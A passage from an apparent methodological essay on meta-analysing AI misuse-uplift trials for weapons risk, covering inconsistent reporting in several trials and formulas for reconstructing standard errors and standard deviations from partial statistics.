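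The Zhang trial is harder to classify. Ten participants from outside the sciences together answered the questions on six of the eight benchmarks, alternating between working with AI and without it. Zhang and colleagues list the number of questions in each benchmark and the number of participants per question, which imply at least 390 attempts, or at least 39 per person on average. Answers from one person tend to resemble each other, as do different people's answers to the same question, so 390 answers from ten people carry less information than single answers from 390 people. The other 47 participants, who could program, did the coding tasks. Each worked in only one arm, but the text does not give the number in each.

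A good statistical model can handle repeated answers. Zhang and colleagues describe such a model in detail for their analysis of participants' written comments, but for the accuracy results they mention only that they adjusted for variability. The interval from 2.63 to 6.87 is narrow for a study of 57 people, and a reader can't tell how much of that precision comes from treating answers as independent.

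Some of the paper's percentages seem to be based on something other than a count of people. One table, captioned as based on the 57 participants, gives the share of each arm who showed various behaviours. It lists 98.5% of the control arm as having done independent research, but no group smaller than 65 can produce that percentage. Every figure in the control column matches a whole number out of 68, and every figure in the AI column matches a whole number out of 77. Most likely, Zhang and colleagues counted each person several times, perhaps once per benchmark. Their widely quoted finding that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty with its safeguards would then mean 69 of 77 such counts. The finding could still be right, but it would be a serious mistake to pool it as if the AI arm had 77 people.

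Amazon's numbers have a smaller discrepancy. Gupta and colleagues report 527 usable participants (they call each a "red team"), but the group sizes in their table add up to 531:

| Domain | AI on second day only | No AI | AI from the start | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 45 | 47 | 45 | 137 |
| Biological | 45 | 45 | 49 | 139 |
| Radiological | 43 | 42 | 35 | 120 |
| Nuclear | 45 | 44 | 46 | 135 |

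The paper does not explain the gap of four people, but it is less than 1% and would hardly change any weight in a meta-analysis. Someone pooling the trials could use the group sizes as reported and ask Amazon about the difference. The paper also lists 46 technical and 32 operational experts who scored the plans, a total of 78, while its conclusion gives 67. The radiological and nuclear panels had 11 technical experts each and largely consisted of the same people, which accounts for the difference of 11.

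### Choosing the effect size

Even a fully reported trial offers several candidates for "the result". The Hong trial is the best example because it discloses so much. The preregistered main outcome gives a risk ratio of 0.79. On the cell culture task alone, 53 of 77 people succeeded with AI and 42 of 76 without, a ratio of 1.25. Hong and colleagues also fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks after seeing the results, and it puts the ratio for a typical task at 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. When they broke the tasks into smaller steps, the AI arm was ahead on 21 of the 22 they monitored. (The steps follow one another and involve the same people, so this is much weaker evidence than 21 wins in 22 separate contests.)

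The choice of outcome also changes the trial's weight in a pooled estimate. Under the standard formula, the main outcome has a weight of 2.4 because so few people succeeded, while the cell culture task has a weight of about 60. Choosing the cell culture task would therefore give the same 153 people about 25 times as much influence and move their result from slightly below 1 to clearly above it. The sensible course is to fix a rule before looking at any results, such as always using the preregistered main outcome, and to check afterwards how much the rule affected the pooled estimate.

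For the Zhang trial the problem is what the headline figure measures. The abstract describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate than controls, which sounds like a ratio of success rates. But the main text labels the interval as belonging to an odds ratio, and puts accuracy at about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it. The ratio of those two rates is about 3.5. If 4.16 were really the ratio of the rates, accuracy with AI would be about 21%. The odds ratio is

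(0.17/0.83) / (0.05/0.95) = 3.9

and rounding in the two percentages easily explains the remaining gap. So 4.16 is almost certainly an odds ratio, and novices with AI were about three and a half times as accurate. This is still a large effect, but anyone who entered 4.16 into a meta-analysis of risk ratios would overstate it by nearly a fifth.

The average also hides a wide spread between benchmarks. On a test of virology troubleshooting, the average score was 0.277 with AI and 0.051 without, a ratio of 5.4. On the longest programming task, the AI arm did slightly worse, 0.534 against 0.582. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because everyone received a research paper at the start of that task, which provided much of the help that the AI would otherwise have given. They also accidentally left a required instruction out of one part of the task and had to drop three of its ten grading criteria.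 Both disclosures help a pooler decide whether to include the task.

Anthropic's trials show why a ratio of scores is hard to interpret without the scores themselves. The ratios of 2.53, 1.97 and 1.73 (0.64 divided by 0.37) for successive models are not enough to show that uplift shrank, because the participants changed from novices to experts and the tasks changed too. The control group's score also limits the ratio. If the highest possible score is 1 and the control group averages 0.37, no AI can achieve a ratio above 2.7, and this maximum falls as the control group's average rises. The earlier trial's internet-only score of 25% implies averages of roughly 63% with Claude Opus 4 and 43% with Claude Sonnet 4. The absolute gain was therefore about 38 points from Opus 4, compared with 27 from Mythos Preview. Since the tasks and participants differ, neither the ratios nor the absolute gains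 show which model is more useful to an attacker.

### Thresholds in place of effect sizes

Amazon's trial is the hardest of the large trials to use, despite having the most participants. Gupta and colleagues present the main comparisons in a coloured grid, where each cell gives the difference between the groups on one measure at one stage of a plan. The colour shows whether the difference met the threshold, nearly met it or fell short, and an asterisk marks statistical significance. The paper gives no standard deviations, standard errors or confidence intervals for these differences.

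Reporting only whether uplift reached a threshold leaves out most of the numbers needed to pool trials. In the biological domain, "no material uplift" could mean no difference at all or a consistent gain of nine points on a 100-point scale. Thresholds make sense for a company deciding whether to release a model, and setting them in advance protects against changing the standard after seeing the results.

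An appendix gives the experts' average estimates of how likely a plan was to succeed, but only for plans written with AI. Amazon compared these averages with the historical record of real plots rather than with the control group. In the radiological domain, the experts' estimates of the chance of delivering the weapon averaged 23%, well above the threshold of 7%. Chemical plans averaged 11%, below their threshold of 55%. The thresholds differ because a far larger share of the known chemical plots got as far as using a weapon. Whether a domain exceeds its threshold therefore depends on its history as well as on the AI. Estimating uplift would require the matching averages for people who had no AI.

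The one positive verdict is also difficult to check. Amazon's rule requires the same measure to improve both in plans written from scratch and in revised plans. For the radiological domain, the text reports significant gains on technical measures in plans written from scratch, but it does not name a measure that passed both comparisons. The averages in the appendix give some reason to ask whether any did. Technical experts put the chance of delivery at 28% for radiological plans written from scratch with AI, but only 17% for plans revised with it. Those figures don't contradict the verdict, which may rest on a different measure. A numerical table of the differences and their standard errors would show whether any measure passed both comparisons.

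### Who had which AI, and compared with what

Amazon's trial makes two comparisons. The first compares plans written from scratch by separate groups of people, which is the kind of comparison a meta-analysis normally uses. In the radiological domain, for instance, it compares 35 people with AI to 85 without, because the people who received AI on the second day also count as controls on the first. The second compares one group's plans before and after they revised them with AI on the second day. That group also had four more hours to work, and no group revised its plans without AI, so the trial can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of extra time. The extra time should make uplift easier to find, so the failure to find it in most domains is somewhat more convincing, and any improvement in revised plans is weaker evidence that AI helped.

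How Amazon formed the groups is also unclear. Gupta and colleagues call the study a randomized trial in a table that compares it with earlier work, but when they describe the assignment, they mention an attempt to balance the groups on prior experience with AI models and no random draw. The procedure may well have been random within levels of experience, which would be good practice, but a reviewer assessing the risk of bias would have to ask whether it was. In the Hong trial, an independent statistician randomized the participants with a public source of random numbers, in a way that others can audit.

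The AI varies within trials. Hong and colleagues let participants use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, and two new models arrived during the eight weeks. OpenAI's models accounted for 42% of use, Google's for 33% and Anthropic's for 26%. In the Zhang trial, Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through, and 11% of participants used it. Both trials therefore estimate the effect of having the best models of mid-2025 to choose from, and provide little evidence about any particular model. Amazon tested a single model, which participants saw under an alias and the paper describes only as a pre-release frontier model. Anyone pooling trials to test whether uplift grows with newer models could not place Amazon's trial precisely on the timeline.

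A control arm labelled as AI-free may also include some AI use. Four of the 76 people in the Hong trial's internet arm admitted to occasional use of AI tools. Excluding them did not change any conclusion, and knowing about their AI use lets anyone pooling the trials judge how well the control arm excluded it. Zhang and colleagues could log AI use on their own platform, but acknowledge that participants might have used AI elsewhere.

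Reflection compared Beam with another AI model, so anyone pooling the results should keep this trial separate from those that compare a model with the internet alone. Comparing Beam with a rival that people can already use is reasonable before a release that nobody can withdraw. But if both models tripled a novice's chance of success, the difference between the arms would be zero, and with ten people per arm, the trial could miss even a fairly large difference.

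### What outsiders can obtain

Of the three large trials, the Hong trial comes closest to the standard of a medical trial report. Besides the results for each task, Hong and colleagues publish risk differences and ratios with intervals, and the background of participants in each arm. They also report changes to the protocol, such as lowering the success threshold for one task after the trial had finished but before they knew who had been in which arm. Their statistical analysis plan and code are public, with instructions for rerunning the analysis. They do not mention participant records in their data and code statements.

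| Item | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Gupta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm sizes | Yes | Total, without the split for the coding tasks | Yes, but the sum is four too high |
| Results for each arm | Success rates for every task | Average accuracy on each benchmark | Averages for AI-assisted plans only |
| Uncertainty | Intervals throughout | Interval for the headline result, error bars on some charts | None |
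| Models tested | Named, with shares of use | Named, with shares of use | Not named |
| Analysis plan | Public | None listed | Decision rules described in the paper |
| Analysis code | Public | None listed | None listed |
| Participant records | None listed | None listed | None listed |

Anyone pooling the trials would have to ask all three teams for data to run an analysis that needs individual records. Even the Hong trial's detailed tables do not show which combination of tasks each person passed. An analyst would need this information to combine the tasks differently, because results from the same person are correlated.

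Security doesn't explain the pattern of gaps well. Amazon's appendix describes the attack scenarios in more detail than a meta-analysis requires and includes excerpts from the scoring guidelines, while the paper omits the standard deviations, which are less hazardous to publish. Withholding the model's name is easier to defend because Amazon had found a weakness in it, but the company had fixed the weakness and retested by the time of publication. I think the other omissions reflect ordinary academic habit, because Gupta and colleagues present their work mainly as a framework for running trials, and papers of that kind often treat the data as an illustration.

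Other trials are hard to find. Reflection's is in a subsection on biological weapons, about 100 pages into a report of more than 150 pages that is mostly about how the company trained the model, and the abstract does not mention it. A literature search that screens titles and abstracts, as most systematic reviews do, would miss this trial and probably most of those in system cards. Anyone compiling a full list has to read each developer's documents for each model. Gupta and colleagues also cite a finding from STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, that no single model report met all its criteria.

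### Existing reviews

Gupta and colleagues include a table of ten earlier evaluations with human participants, from a classroom exercise in 2023 to the Hong trial. It lists each evaluation's sample size, design, statistical methods and main finding, and is a good starting point for a search. A pooler should still go back to the original reports, because the paper is inconsistent about study designs. The table describes OpenAI's 2024 study as a randomized trial and Anthropic's as a controlled trial with three arms, but the main text describes both companies' evaluations as lacking control groups and randomization. The paper also credits the Zhang trial to the wrong author.

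A narrative review from mid-2026 went further and tried to draw conclusions. Its author searched Google Scholar and developers' system cards and found 20 relevant papers, 11 of them uplift trials. A table sorts the trials by participants' expertise and by whether the work took place in a laboratory or on a computer. An upward arrow means the AI group did better, a dash means no difference, and an asterisk marks statistical significance. The review concludes that AI clearly helps novices with computer-based tasks but has a marginal effect in the laboratory. It also notes that nobody has run a laboratory trial with experts.

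The review identifies a real and important gap, but its arrows have the usual weaknesses of vote counting. The Los Alamos trial of ten people gets the same upward arrow as an Anthropic trial several times its size. The review also infers from two laboratory trials with non-significant results that any uplift for novices in the laboratory is too small to be dangerous. The data do not support that inference, because the Hong trial's main result is compatible with more than a doubling of the success rate. At one point the review also reports that nobody in the Hong trial completed all the core tasks, when nine people did.

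The author did not try to pool the trials, explaining that the tasks are often too dissimilar to compare accurately. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no formal meta-analysis of misuse uplift trials. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a systematic review and meta-analysis of human–AI collaboration more generally. For misuse, the nearest equivalent is the Bayesian model in the Hong trial, which pools five tasks performed by the same 153 people.

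## Reconstructing effects from partial statistics

When a trial's report withholds the figures a meta-analysis needs, reviewers can sometimes derive them from what it does publish. They can calculate a standard error from a confidence interval, or the standard error of a risk ratio from the number of participants and successes in each arm. They can only guess other figures, such as the spread of scores in a trial that reports only a ratio.

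### From an interval to a standard error

A 95% interval normally runs 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, so its whole width is 3.92 standard errors. For a ratio the arithmetic is done on logarithms. With *L* and *U* as the lower and upper limits,

SE = (ln *U* − ln *L*) / 3.92

The divisor is 3.29 for a 90% interval and 5.15 for a 99% one. A difference between mean scores needs no logarithms, but Higgins and colleagues warn that arms of fewer than about 60 people need the *t* distribution, which makes the divisor larger. With nine people per arm, the divisor for a 95% interval is 4.24, and using 3.92 instead would give the trial about 15% less weight than it should have.

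The headline interval in Zhang and colleagues, 2.63 to 6.87, gives a standard error of (1.927 − 0.967)/3.92, or 0.245, on the log scale. This calculation assumes that the estimate is at the midpoint of the interval on that scale. The midpoint corresponds to 4.25, slightly above the published estimate of 4.16, so the lower half of the interval implies a standard error of 0.234 and the upper half 0.256. This difference is too small to worry about, but a large one would suggest a misprint or an interval built in some other way.

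The 4.16 is almost certainly an odds ratio, so the 0.245 belongs to the log odds ratio and can't be used with risk ratios. A pooler who knows the control arm's success rate *p* can convert:

RR = OR / (1 − *p* + *p* × OR)

If accuracy in the control arm is 5%, the odds ratio of 4.16 converts to a risk ratio of 3.6, with limits of 2.4 and 5.3. Those limits are too narrow because the conversion treats the 5% as exactly known. It is safer to calculate odds ratios for the trials that published their counts instead, as Higgins and colleagues advise.

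A recovered standard error can also be compared with the size of the trial. For simple counts,

SE(ln OR) = √(1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c* + 1/*d*)

where *a* and *b* are the successes and failures in one arm and *c* and *d* those in the other. At accuracies of 17% and 5%, this comes to 0.245 when each arm has about 470 independent answers. The benchmark descriptions imply at least 390 written answers in both arms together, from ten people. There may have been far more answers than that minimum, and comparing the arms on the same questions may have removed some noise. Still, the width of the interval doesn't look like one that makes much allowance for how few people gave the answers, and a cautious pooler would widen it.

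### Counts, intervals and P values compared

Hong and colleagues published counts, an interval and a P value for the same outcome, so their trial shows how well each route works. The counts, 4 of 77 with AI and 5 of 76 without, give a log risk ratio of −0.24 and a standard error of

√(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76) = 0.65

The published interval of 0.24 to 2.62 gives 0.61 instead, because the team used the Koopman score method, which suits rare successes better than the standard formula and produces a somewhat different width. A pooler couldn't tell from the interval alone that the team had used a different method, since the interval is almost perfectly symmetric on the log scale.

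To get a standard error from an exact P value, the pooler looks up the *Z* value that would produce it on a normal curve and divides:

SE = |effect| / *Z*

This works if the P value was calculated from the effect divided by its standard error. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided Fisher's exact test, so using their P of 0.759 this way causes problems whether the pooler treats it as one-sided or two-sided.

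| Starting point | Standard error | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Counts | 0.65 | 2.4 |
| 95% interval | 0.61 | 2.7 |
| P value, taken as two-sided | 0.77 | 1.7 |
| P value, taken as one-sided | 0.34 | 8.9 |

The last row uses the correct reading of the test but gives the worst answer. When the effect is close to zero, the method divides one small number by another, so a modest difference between two kinds of test becomes a large error. The method is more accurate when the effect is clearer. On the cell culture task, the P value was 0.059 and the counts give a standard error of 0.129. Reading the P value as one-sided gives an estimate of 0.140, and reading it as two-sided gives 0.116.

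Many reports give only "P < 0.05". Higgins and colleagues suggest treating this as P = 0.05, which gives the largest standard error consistent with the claim. They offer no equivalent for "not significant", which could mean any P value from 0.05 to 1.

### Standard deviations, and the unlabelled "±"

Trials that score participants need a standard deviation (SD) for each arm. If a report gives the standard error of an arm's mean instead,

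SD = SE × √*n*

If it gives only the standard error of the difference between the two means, then

SD = SE / √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)

and the pooler uses the result for both arms, on the assumption that their spreads are equal. The standard error of a log ratio of means follows from the SDs, the means and the arm sizes:

SE ≈ √( *s*₁²/(*n*₁*m*₁²) + *s*₂²/(*n*₂*m*₂²) )

This approximation is least accurate for small arms with widely spread scores. Misidentifying a reported quantity can cause far larger errors. Higgins and colleagues warn that mistaking a standard error for an SD is especially misleading, and this is easy to do when a report prints "±" without a label. Suppose nine people with AI average 0.60 ± 0.12 and nine without it average 0.30 ± 0.12. The ratio of the means is 2.0 whatever the 0.12 represents, but the precision of that ratio depends on whether 0.12 is an SD or a standard error.

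| "±" taken as | SD in each arm | 95% interval for the ratio | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0.12 | 1.49 to 2.68 | 45 |
| Half of a 95% interval | 0.16 | 1.37 to 2.92 | 27 |
| Standard error | 0.36 | 0.83 to 4.81 | 5 |

Confusing an SD with a standard error changes the weight by a factor of *n*, here nine. The mistake therefore distorts the weight more in larger trials, which dominate a pooled result.

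### Medians, ranges and quartiles

Some teams report a median with the lowest and highest scores, or with the quartiles, usually because the scores are lopsided. Hozo, Djulbegovic and Hozo (2005), in *Estimating the mean and variance from the median, range, and the size*, gave the first widely used way of turning these into a mean and an SD. Write *a* and *b* for the lowest and highest scores and *med* for the median. For up to 25 people,

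mean ≈ (*a* + 2*med* + *b*)/4

and for more than 25 the median itself serves as the mean. The SD has three formulas:

- up to 15 people: √( [(*b* − *a*)² + (*a* − 2*med* + *b*)²/4] / 12 )
- 16 to 70 people: (*b* − *a*)/4
- more than 70 people: (*b* − *a*)/6

The jumps at 15 and 70 are a weakness. The range of a sample grows steadily as people join it, since each newcomer might set a new record, so the divisor ought to grow steadily too. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Estimating the sample mean and standard deviation from the sample size*, worked out how fast it grows for normally distributed scores. Their estimate is

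SD ≈ (*b* − *a*) / [2Φ⁻¹((*n* − 0.375)/(*n* + 0.25))]

where Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share *p* of the curve below it. From the quartiles *q*₁ and *q*₃ the estimate is

SD ≈ (*q*₃ − *q*₁) / [2Φ⁻¹((0.75*n* − 0.125)/(*n* + 0.25))]

In their simulations with normally distributed data, Hozo's estimate ranged from 20% too low to 20% too high depending on the sample size, while their own was nearly unbiased. With skewed data, their estimate was off by about 5%. These figures are averages over a thousand simulated samples, so the error in any one small trial can be much larger.

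Luo and colleagues did the same for the mean in *Optimally estimating the sample mean from the sample size, median, mid-range* (2015). They average the median with the midpoint of the range, and give the midpoint less weight as the sample grows, because extreme scores are erratic. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From Five‐Number Summary to Absolute Heterogeneity*, a review of these methods, give the working version as

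mean ≈ *w*(*a* + *b*)/2 + (1 − *w*)*med*, with *w* = 4/(4 + *n*^0.75)

and, when only the quartiles are available,

mean ≈ (0.7 + 0.39/*n*)(*q*₁ + *q*₃)/2 + (0.3 − 0.39/*n*)*med*

For an arm of ten people with a median of 0.40 and scores from 0.10 to 0.90, Hozo's formulas give a mean of 0.45 and an SD of 0.23. Luo's formula gives a mean of 0.44, and Wan's exact table for small samples gives an SD of 0.26. The means hardly differ, but using the smaller SD would give the trial about 25% more weight.

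The main risk is the assumption of normality, because uplift scores may be far from normal. On a hard task, most people may score zero. If eight out of ten do, both quartiles are zero, so the estimated SD is zero and the arm appears perfectly precise. The range formula also fails on all-or-nothing scores. Five zeros and five ones have an SD of 0.53, but Wan's formula gives 0.32. Yang and colleagues recommend first testing the published summary for skewness and, if it is skewed, using a method that fits a skewed distribution. One such method, in *Simulation-based estimation of mean and standard deviation for meta-analysis*, generates many artificial datasets and keeps those whose summaries best match the published ones. It works well on skewed data but less well with fewer than about 40 people, and most arms in misuse trials are smaller than that.

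### Which omission costs most

Anthropic's 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4 is a good test case because its main result is a ratio of mean scores, 2.53. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) gives the group sizes as 8 to 10. Anyone pooling the trial from these figures alone lacks the exact group sizes and the standard deviations.

The arm sizes don't matter much. A trial's weight is proportional to its number of participants, so having ten per arm instead of eight raises the weight by only a quarter.

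The SDs are easier to judge as coefficients of variation (the SD divided by the mean). With nine people per arm and the same coefficient *c* in both, the standard error of the log ratio is *c*√(2/9). If *c* is 0.3, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from 1.9 to 3.3, which looks like solid evidence that the AI at least nearly doubles scores. If *c* is 0.8, the interval runs from 1.2 to 5.3 and barely excludes no effect. The trial gets seven times as much weight at 0.3 as at 0.8, and either value of *c* could be right for novices writing long plans.

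Publishing the two SDs in the system card would have settled the matter at little risk.

### Borrowing a standard deviation

When a report gives no way to work out a trial's standard deviation (SD), a meta-analyst can borrow one from other trials. The simplest method uses the average variance of the trials that reported one. Higgins and colleagues cite two case studies by Furukawa and colleagues in which borrowed SDs gave approximately correct pooled results. They consider borrowing reasonable for a few trials that supply a small part of the data, but say it should not be done when most of the trials lack SDs.

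Weir, Butcher and colleagues (2018) ran a harder test in *Dealing with missing standard deviation and mean values in meta-analysis*. They took the records of 3,268 patients from 58 sites of a carotid surgery trial and treated each site as a separate trial, so they knew the pooled result from complete data. Then they deleted some SDs, filled them in by several methods, and pooled the differences in length of hospital stay. The table shows the width of each pooled interval divided by the width from complete data, so 1.00 means the widths are equal.

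| Trials missing an SD | Estimated from the range | Borrowed average | Estimated from quartiles | Trials left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 1.05 | 1.18 | 0.73 | 1.28 |
| 10 of 20 | 1.07 | 2.20 | 3.93 | 1.41 |
| 15 of 30 | 1.17 | 1.87 | 2.28 | 2.19 |

Bias was small throughout, under 0.3 days. Borrowing the average did better than leaving the trials out in six of the eight scenarios that Weir and colleagues tabulate, usually by a little, and much worse in one. The quartile method's intervals were sometimes too wide and, with five trials, narrower than the complete data could justify, which is arguably worse. Some patients stay in hospital for weeks, and quartiles don't reflect those long stays, so the method probably made some trials look far more precise than they were.

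Estimating the SD from the range clearly outperformed the other methods, although Higgins and colleagues advise never doing this because ranges are unstable. Weir and colleagues partly addressed this objection by using a lookup table that adjusts for sample size. Outliers are also less of a problem in uplift trials because scores have a maximum, whereas one very long hospital stay can greatly widen the range. A published range therefore seems worth using for a small arm, unless participants are likely to score either zero or the maximum.

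These tests had at least three complete trials to borrow an SD from, averaging about 60 patients each. Someone pooling misuse trials might have only one or two, with ten people per arm and a different scoring scale. Borrowing the coefficient of variation instead of the SD accounts for the difference in scale, but an SD measured in ten people is still imprecise.

Most of the more sophisticated methods that Weir and colleagues review also assume that SDs are missing at random, meaning for reasons unrelated to their size. If a developer withholds the SD because it would reveal an alarming result, the missing value is likely to differ from the published ones, and modelling cannot detect that difference from the published values alone.

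How much a wrongly guessed SD distorts the result depends on the choice of effect size. For a difference in means or a ratio of means, the SD affects only the trial's weight in the pooled estimate. For a standardized mean difference, it is also the denominator of the effect. A gap of 0.27 points is 1.35 standard deviations if the SD is 0.20, but 0.56 if the SD is 0.48. Choosing a high SD as a precaution would therefore shrink the estimated uplift, which in a misuse trial errs toward understating the risk.

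### Reading numbers from a chart

Some trials' scores are published only in a chart. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes one such trial, in which 20 molecular biologists with PhDs, in two groups, wrote reports on new biological workflows. The text reports only that the group with AI scored roughly twice as high. If "roughly twice" covers anything from 1.8 to 2.2 times, the log ratio could be anywhere from 0.59 to 0.79.

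Digitizing the chart can narrow this down. The pooler marks two points on the vertical axis with known values *v*₁ and *v*₂, notes their pixel heights *y*₁ and *y*₂, and converts the height *y* of any bar:

value = *v*₁ + (*y* − *y*₁)(*v*₂ − *v*₁)/(*y*₂ − *y*₁)

Measuring values from a published chart requires a sharp enough image and an evenly spaced axis (a logarithmic one needs the logarithms of the values). If a scale from 0 to 1 covers 400 pixels, misplacing the top of a bar by two pixels shifts the score by 0.005, which is trivial next to the sampling error of a small trial. The same mistake on an error bar 20 pixels long changes the standard error by 10% and the trial's weight by about a fifth, which is also tolerable. The serious problem is an unlabeled error bar, which could show a standard deviation or a standard error and so creates the same ninefold ambiguity as an unlabeled "±".

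A chart that plots every participant as a dot is much better, because the pooler can read off the scores and calculate the SD directly. Dots can overlap, though, so the pooler should check that the number visible matches the arm size.

The card's virology results show why the control score has to be read off the chart separately for each trial. Participants averaged 0.52 in three days with Claude Opus 4.6, 0.61 in four days with Opus 4.5, and 0.50 in two days with Opus 4. The text gives these averages, but the control scores are again in a chart. Using one control score for all three trials would mix the effect of the AI with the effect of extra time.

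### Limits that need no guess

Even when a missing SD can't be recovered, arithmetic may restrict it. Take scores between 0 and 1 with mean *m*. Squaring a number in that range never makes it larger, so the average of the squared scores is at most *m*. The variance is the average of the squares minus *m*², and therefore

variance ≤ *m*(1 − *m*)

Scores reach this maximum only when every score is exactly 0 or 1. For the usual sample SD, which divides by *n* − 1, the maximum is higher by a factor of *n*/(*n* − 1).

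The limit can settle what a "±" means. In an arm of nine people with a mean of 0.30, the SD can't exceed 0.49. A reported "± 0.17" can't be a standard error in that arm, because the SD would then be 0.51. The "± 0.12" in the earlier example remains ambiguous, because reading it as a standard error gives a possible SD of 0.36.

Knowing that scores were capped at 100% would also help with the ratio of 2.53, which comes from averages of about 63% and 25%. A coefficient of variation of 0.8 in the AI arm would mean an SD of 0.51, about the largest possible for nine people with that average, so nearly all of them would have had to score either 0% or 100%. In the control arm it would mean an SD of 0.20, which is unremarkable. With coefficients of 0.8 for the controls and a more plausible 0.4 for the AI arm, the interval for the ratio is 1.4 to 4.5. But this reasoning only works if scores can't exceed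 100%, and Ho and Berg found that the system card doesn't give the range of possible scores.

A claim of statistical significance sets a second limit. If a difference *d* is significant at the 5% level, its standard error is at most *d* divided by the critical value (about 2).

Both limits apply to the average scores of 0.64 and 0.37 from Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos Preview. The total of 33 experts is not enough to determine the arm sizes, because the card lists a virology protocol trial and a catastrophic scenario trial separately, and the 33 might have formed two arms or several. The table therefore covers two possibilities for the arms behind these scores.

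| Assumed arms | Largest SE that the scores allow | Largest SE if significant at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 17 and 16 | 0.173 | 0.132 |
| 11 and 11 | 0.215 | 0.129 |

The difference is 0.27. A narrative review reports it as significant, and if that is right, the significance limit on the standard error is the tighter one under either assumption and barely depends on the arm sizes. Neither limit shows how small the standard error might be. With an SD of 0.20 and arms of 17 and 16, it would be 0.070, and the trial would get about three and a half times the weight it gets at the limit of 0.132. The available statistics therefore support a difference of 0.27 with a standard error no larger than about 0.13.

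A result reported only as "not significant" sets a minimum for the standard error. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* reports a gain of 0.88 points out of 10 in the accuracy of experts' answers. Suppose a pooler knew only the size of the gain, that the 50 experts were split into equal arms, and that the gain was not significant. Under an ordinary 5% test, the standard error would have to be above 0.44, and on a scale from 0 to 10 it would have to be below 1.44. But OpenAI corrected for multiple tests, which made the test stricter, so the true minimum is lower than 0.44. Calculating it requires the corrected threshold.

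A grid of differences with asterisks for significance, like the one in Gupta and colleagues, can give both upper and lower bounds on the standard error. Suppose a gain of 9 points has an asterisk and a gain of 7 on the same scale doesn't. If the measures have similar spreads and the same test applies to all of them, the standard error lies between about 3.5 and 4.5 points. The weight is then uncertain by a factor of 1.7, far less than a factor of seven. The pooler should compare only measures of the same kind, since estimates of a plan's overall success may vary much more than ratings of a single step.

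### GRIM and SPRITE

Psychologists and data sleuths have developed two further tools for checking published summaries. GRIM (granularity-related inconsistency of means), developed by Nick Brown and James Heathers, checks whether a reported mean is possible for the number of people. Whole-number scores add up to a whole number, so the mean multiplied by the number of people must also be a whole number, allowing for rounding. For example, nine people can average 5.44, which is 49/9, but not 5.48, because the next possible mean is 50/9, or 5.56.

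A pooler can use the test in reverse to find a missing arm size. If a report gives an arm's mean as 5.44 and says that arms had 8 to 10 people, that arm had nine, because neither eight nor ten whole-number scores can produce that mean. The same check works on percentages, such as those in the Zhang trial.

GRIM loses power as arms grow or rounding gets coarser. With means given to two decimals, every value is possible once an arm has 100 people. Anthropic reported the average number of critical failures in its virology trials to only one decimal. The averages were 6.6 with Opus 4.6, 5.6 with Opus 4.5 and 8.4 with Opus 4, and groups of any size from seven to ten could have produced all three. Averaging across graders also weakens the test, because if three experts score each of nine plans, the mean is taken over 27 scores.

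SPRITE (sample parameter reconstruction via iterative techniques), by Heathers and colleagues, builds sets of scores that fit a published mean, SD, arm size and scale. A program starts with any set that has the right mean. It then repeatedly raises one score and lowers another by the same amount, which changes the SD but not the mean, until the SD matches. Running it many times from different starting points produces a collection of possible datasets.

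For a very small arm there may be only a few. Suppose five people have whole-number scores from 0 to 10, with a mean of 2.0 and an SD of 2.0. Only two sets fit:

- 5, 3, 1, 1, 0
- 4, 4, 2, 0, 0

If another trial counts a score of 4 or more as success, this arm had either one success or two, and the pooler can run the analysis both ways. With 40 people, there are so many possible sets of scores that rebuilding them may do little to narrow down how many passed. Rebuilding people's scores also has privacy implications.

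SPRITE can't supply a missing SD, because it works by searching for datasets that match a reported one. If it finds no dataset that matches, the published figures are inconsistent or mislabelled, which is a reason to contact the team before pooling anything.

### When to give a range

A single pooled figure is fine when the missing number can be calculated from the reported ones, as when a standard error is derived from a labelled interval. When the number is a guess, the analyst should repeat the pooling across the range of plausible values. Weir and colleagues describe a simple way to do this from Ma and colleagues, which replaces the missing variances first with the smallest variance in the other trials and then with the largest.

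How much a guessed SD matters depends on the other trials in the pool. In an invented example, two fully reported trials found ratios of means of 1.3 and 1.4, with standard errors of 0.15 and 0.20 on the log scale. A third trial, with nine people per arm, found a ratio of 2.53 but published no SDs. The table gives the random-effects results.

| Treatment of the third trial | Pooled ratio | 95% interval |
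|---|---|---|
| Left out | 1.34 | 1.06 to 1.69 |
| Coefficient of variation of 0.8 | 1.45 | 1.10 to 1.92 |
| Coefficient of variation of 0.3 | 1.68 | 1.07 to 2.63 |

Assuming smaller SDs for the third trial makes the pooled result less precise. Chance no longer explains why that trial disagrees with the other two, so the estimated heterogeneity rises and the pooled interval widens. Guessing too small an SD for one trial can therefore create the appearance of real variation in AI's effect on people. There is also no "conservative" SD that is sure to give the widest interval.

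The pooler in this example should report an average ratio of about 1.5 to 1.7 with the third trial included and 1.3 without it, and should print all three intervals. All three lie above 1, so the conclusion that AI helps doesn't depend on the guess about the missing SDs, but the size of the effect does. If the intervals had fallen on both sides of 1, that conclusion would have depended on the missing SDs, and no pooled figure would be worth quoting until the third team released them.

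## What redacted tasks do to a combined estimate

Even if every team published an exact effect size and standard error, anyone pooling the trials would still have to decide which ones belong in the same average. That depends on who the participants were, what they had to do, how hard it was, how long they had, how the team scored them, what the control arm could use, and whether the AI's safeguards were on. Redaction removes much of this information, and no formula can recover it from the effect sizes.

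### Pooling two trials with known tasks

Two of the large trials have usable standard errors. Zhang and colleagues reported a ratio of 4.16 (1.43 on the log scale), with a standard error of 0.245 calculated from the interval. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial has a log ratio of −0.24, with a standard error of 0.65 calculated from the counts. Zhang's ratio is almost certainly an odds ratio and Hong's a risk ratio, but the difference hardly matters here because success was so rare in Hong's trial that its odds ratio is 0.78 and its risk ratio is 0.79.

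| | Fixed effect | Random effects |
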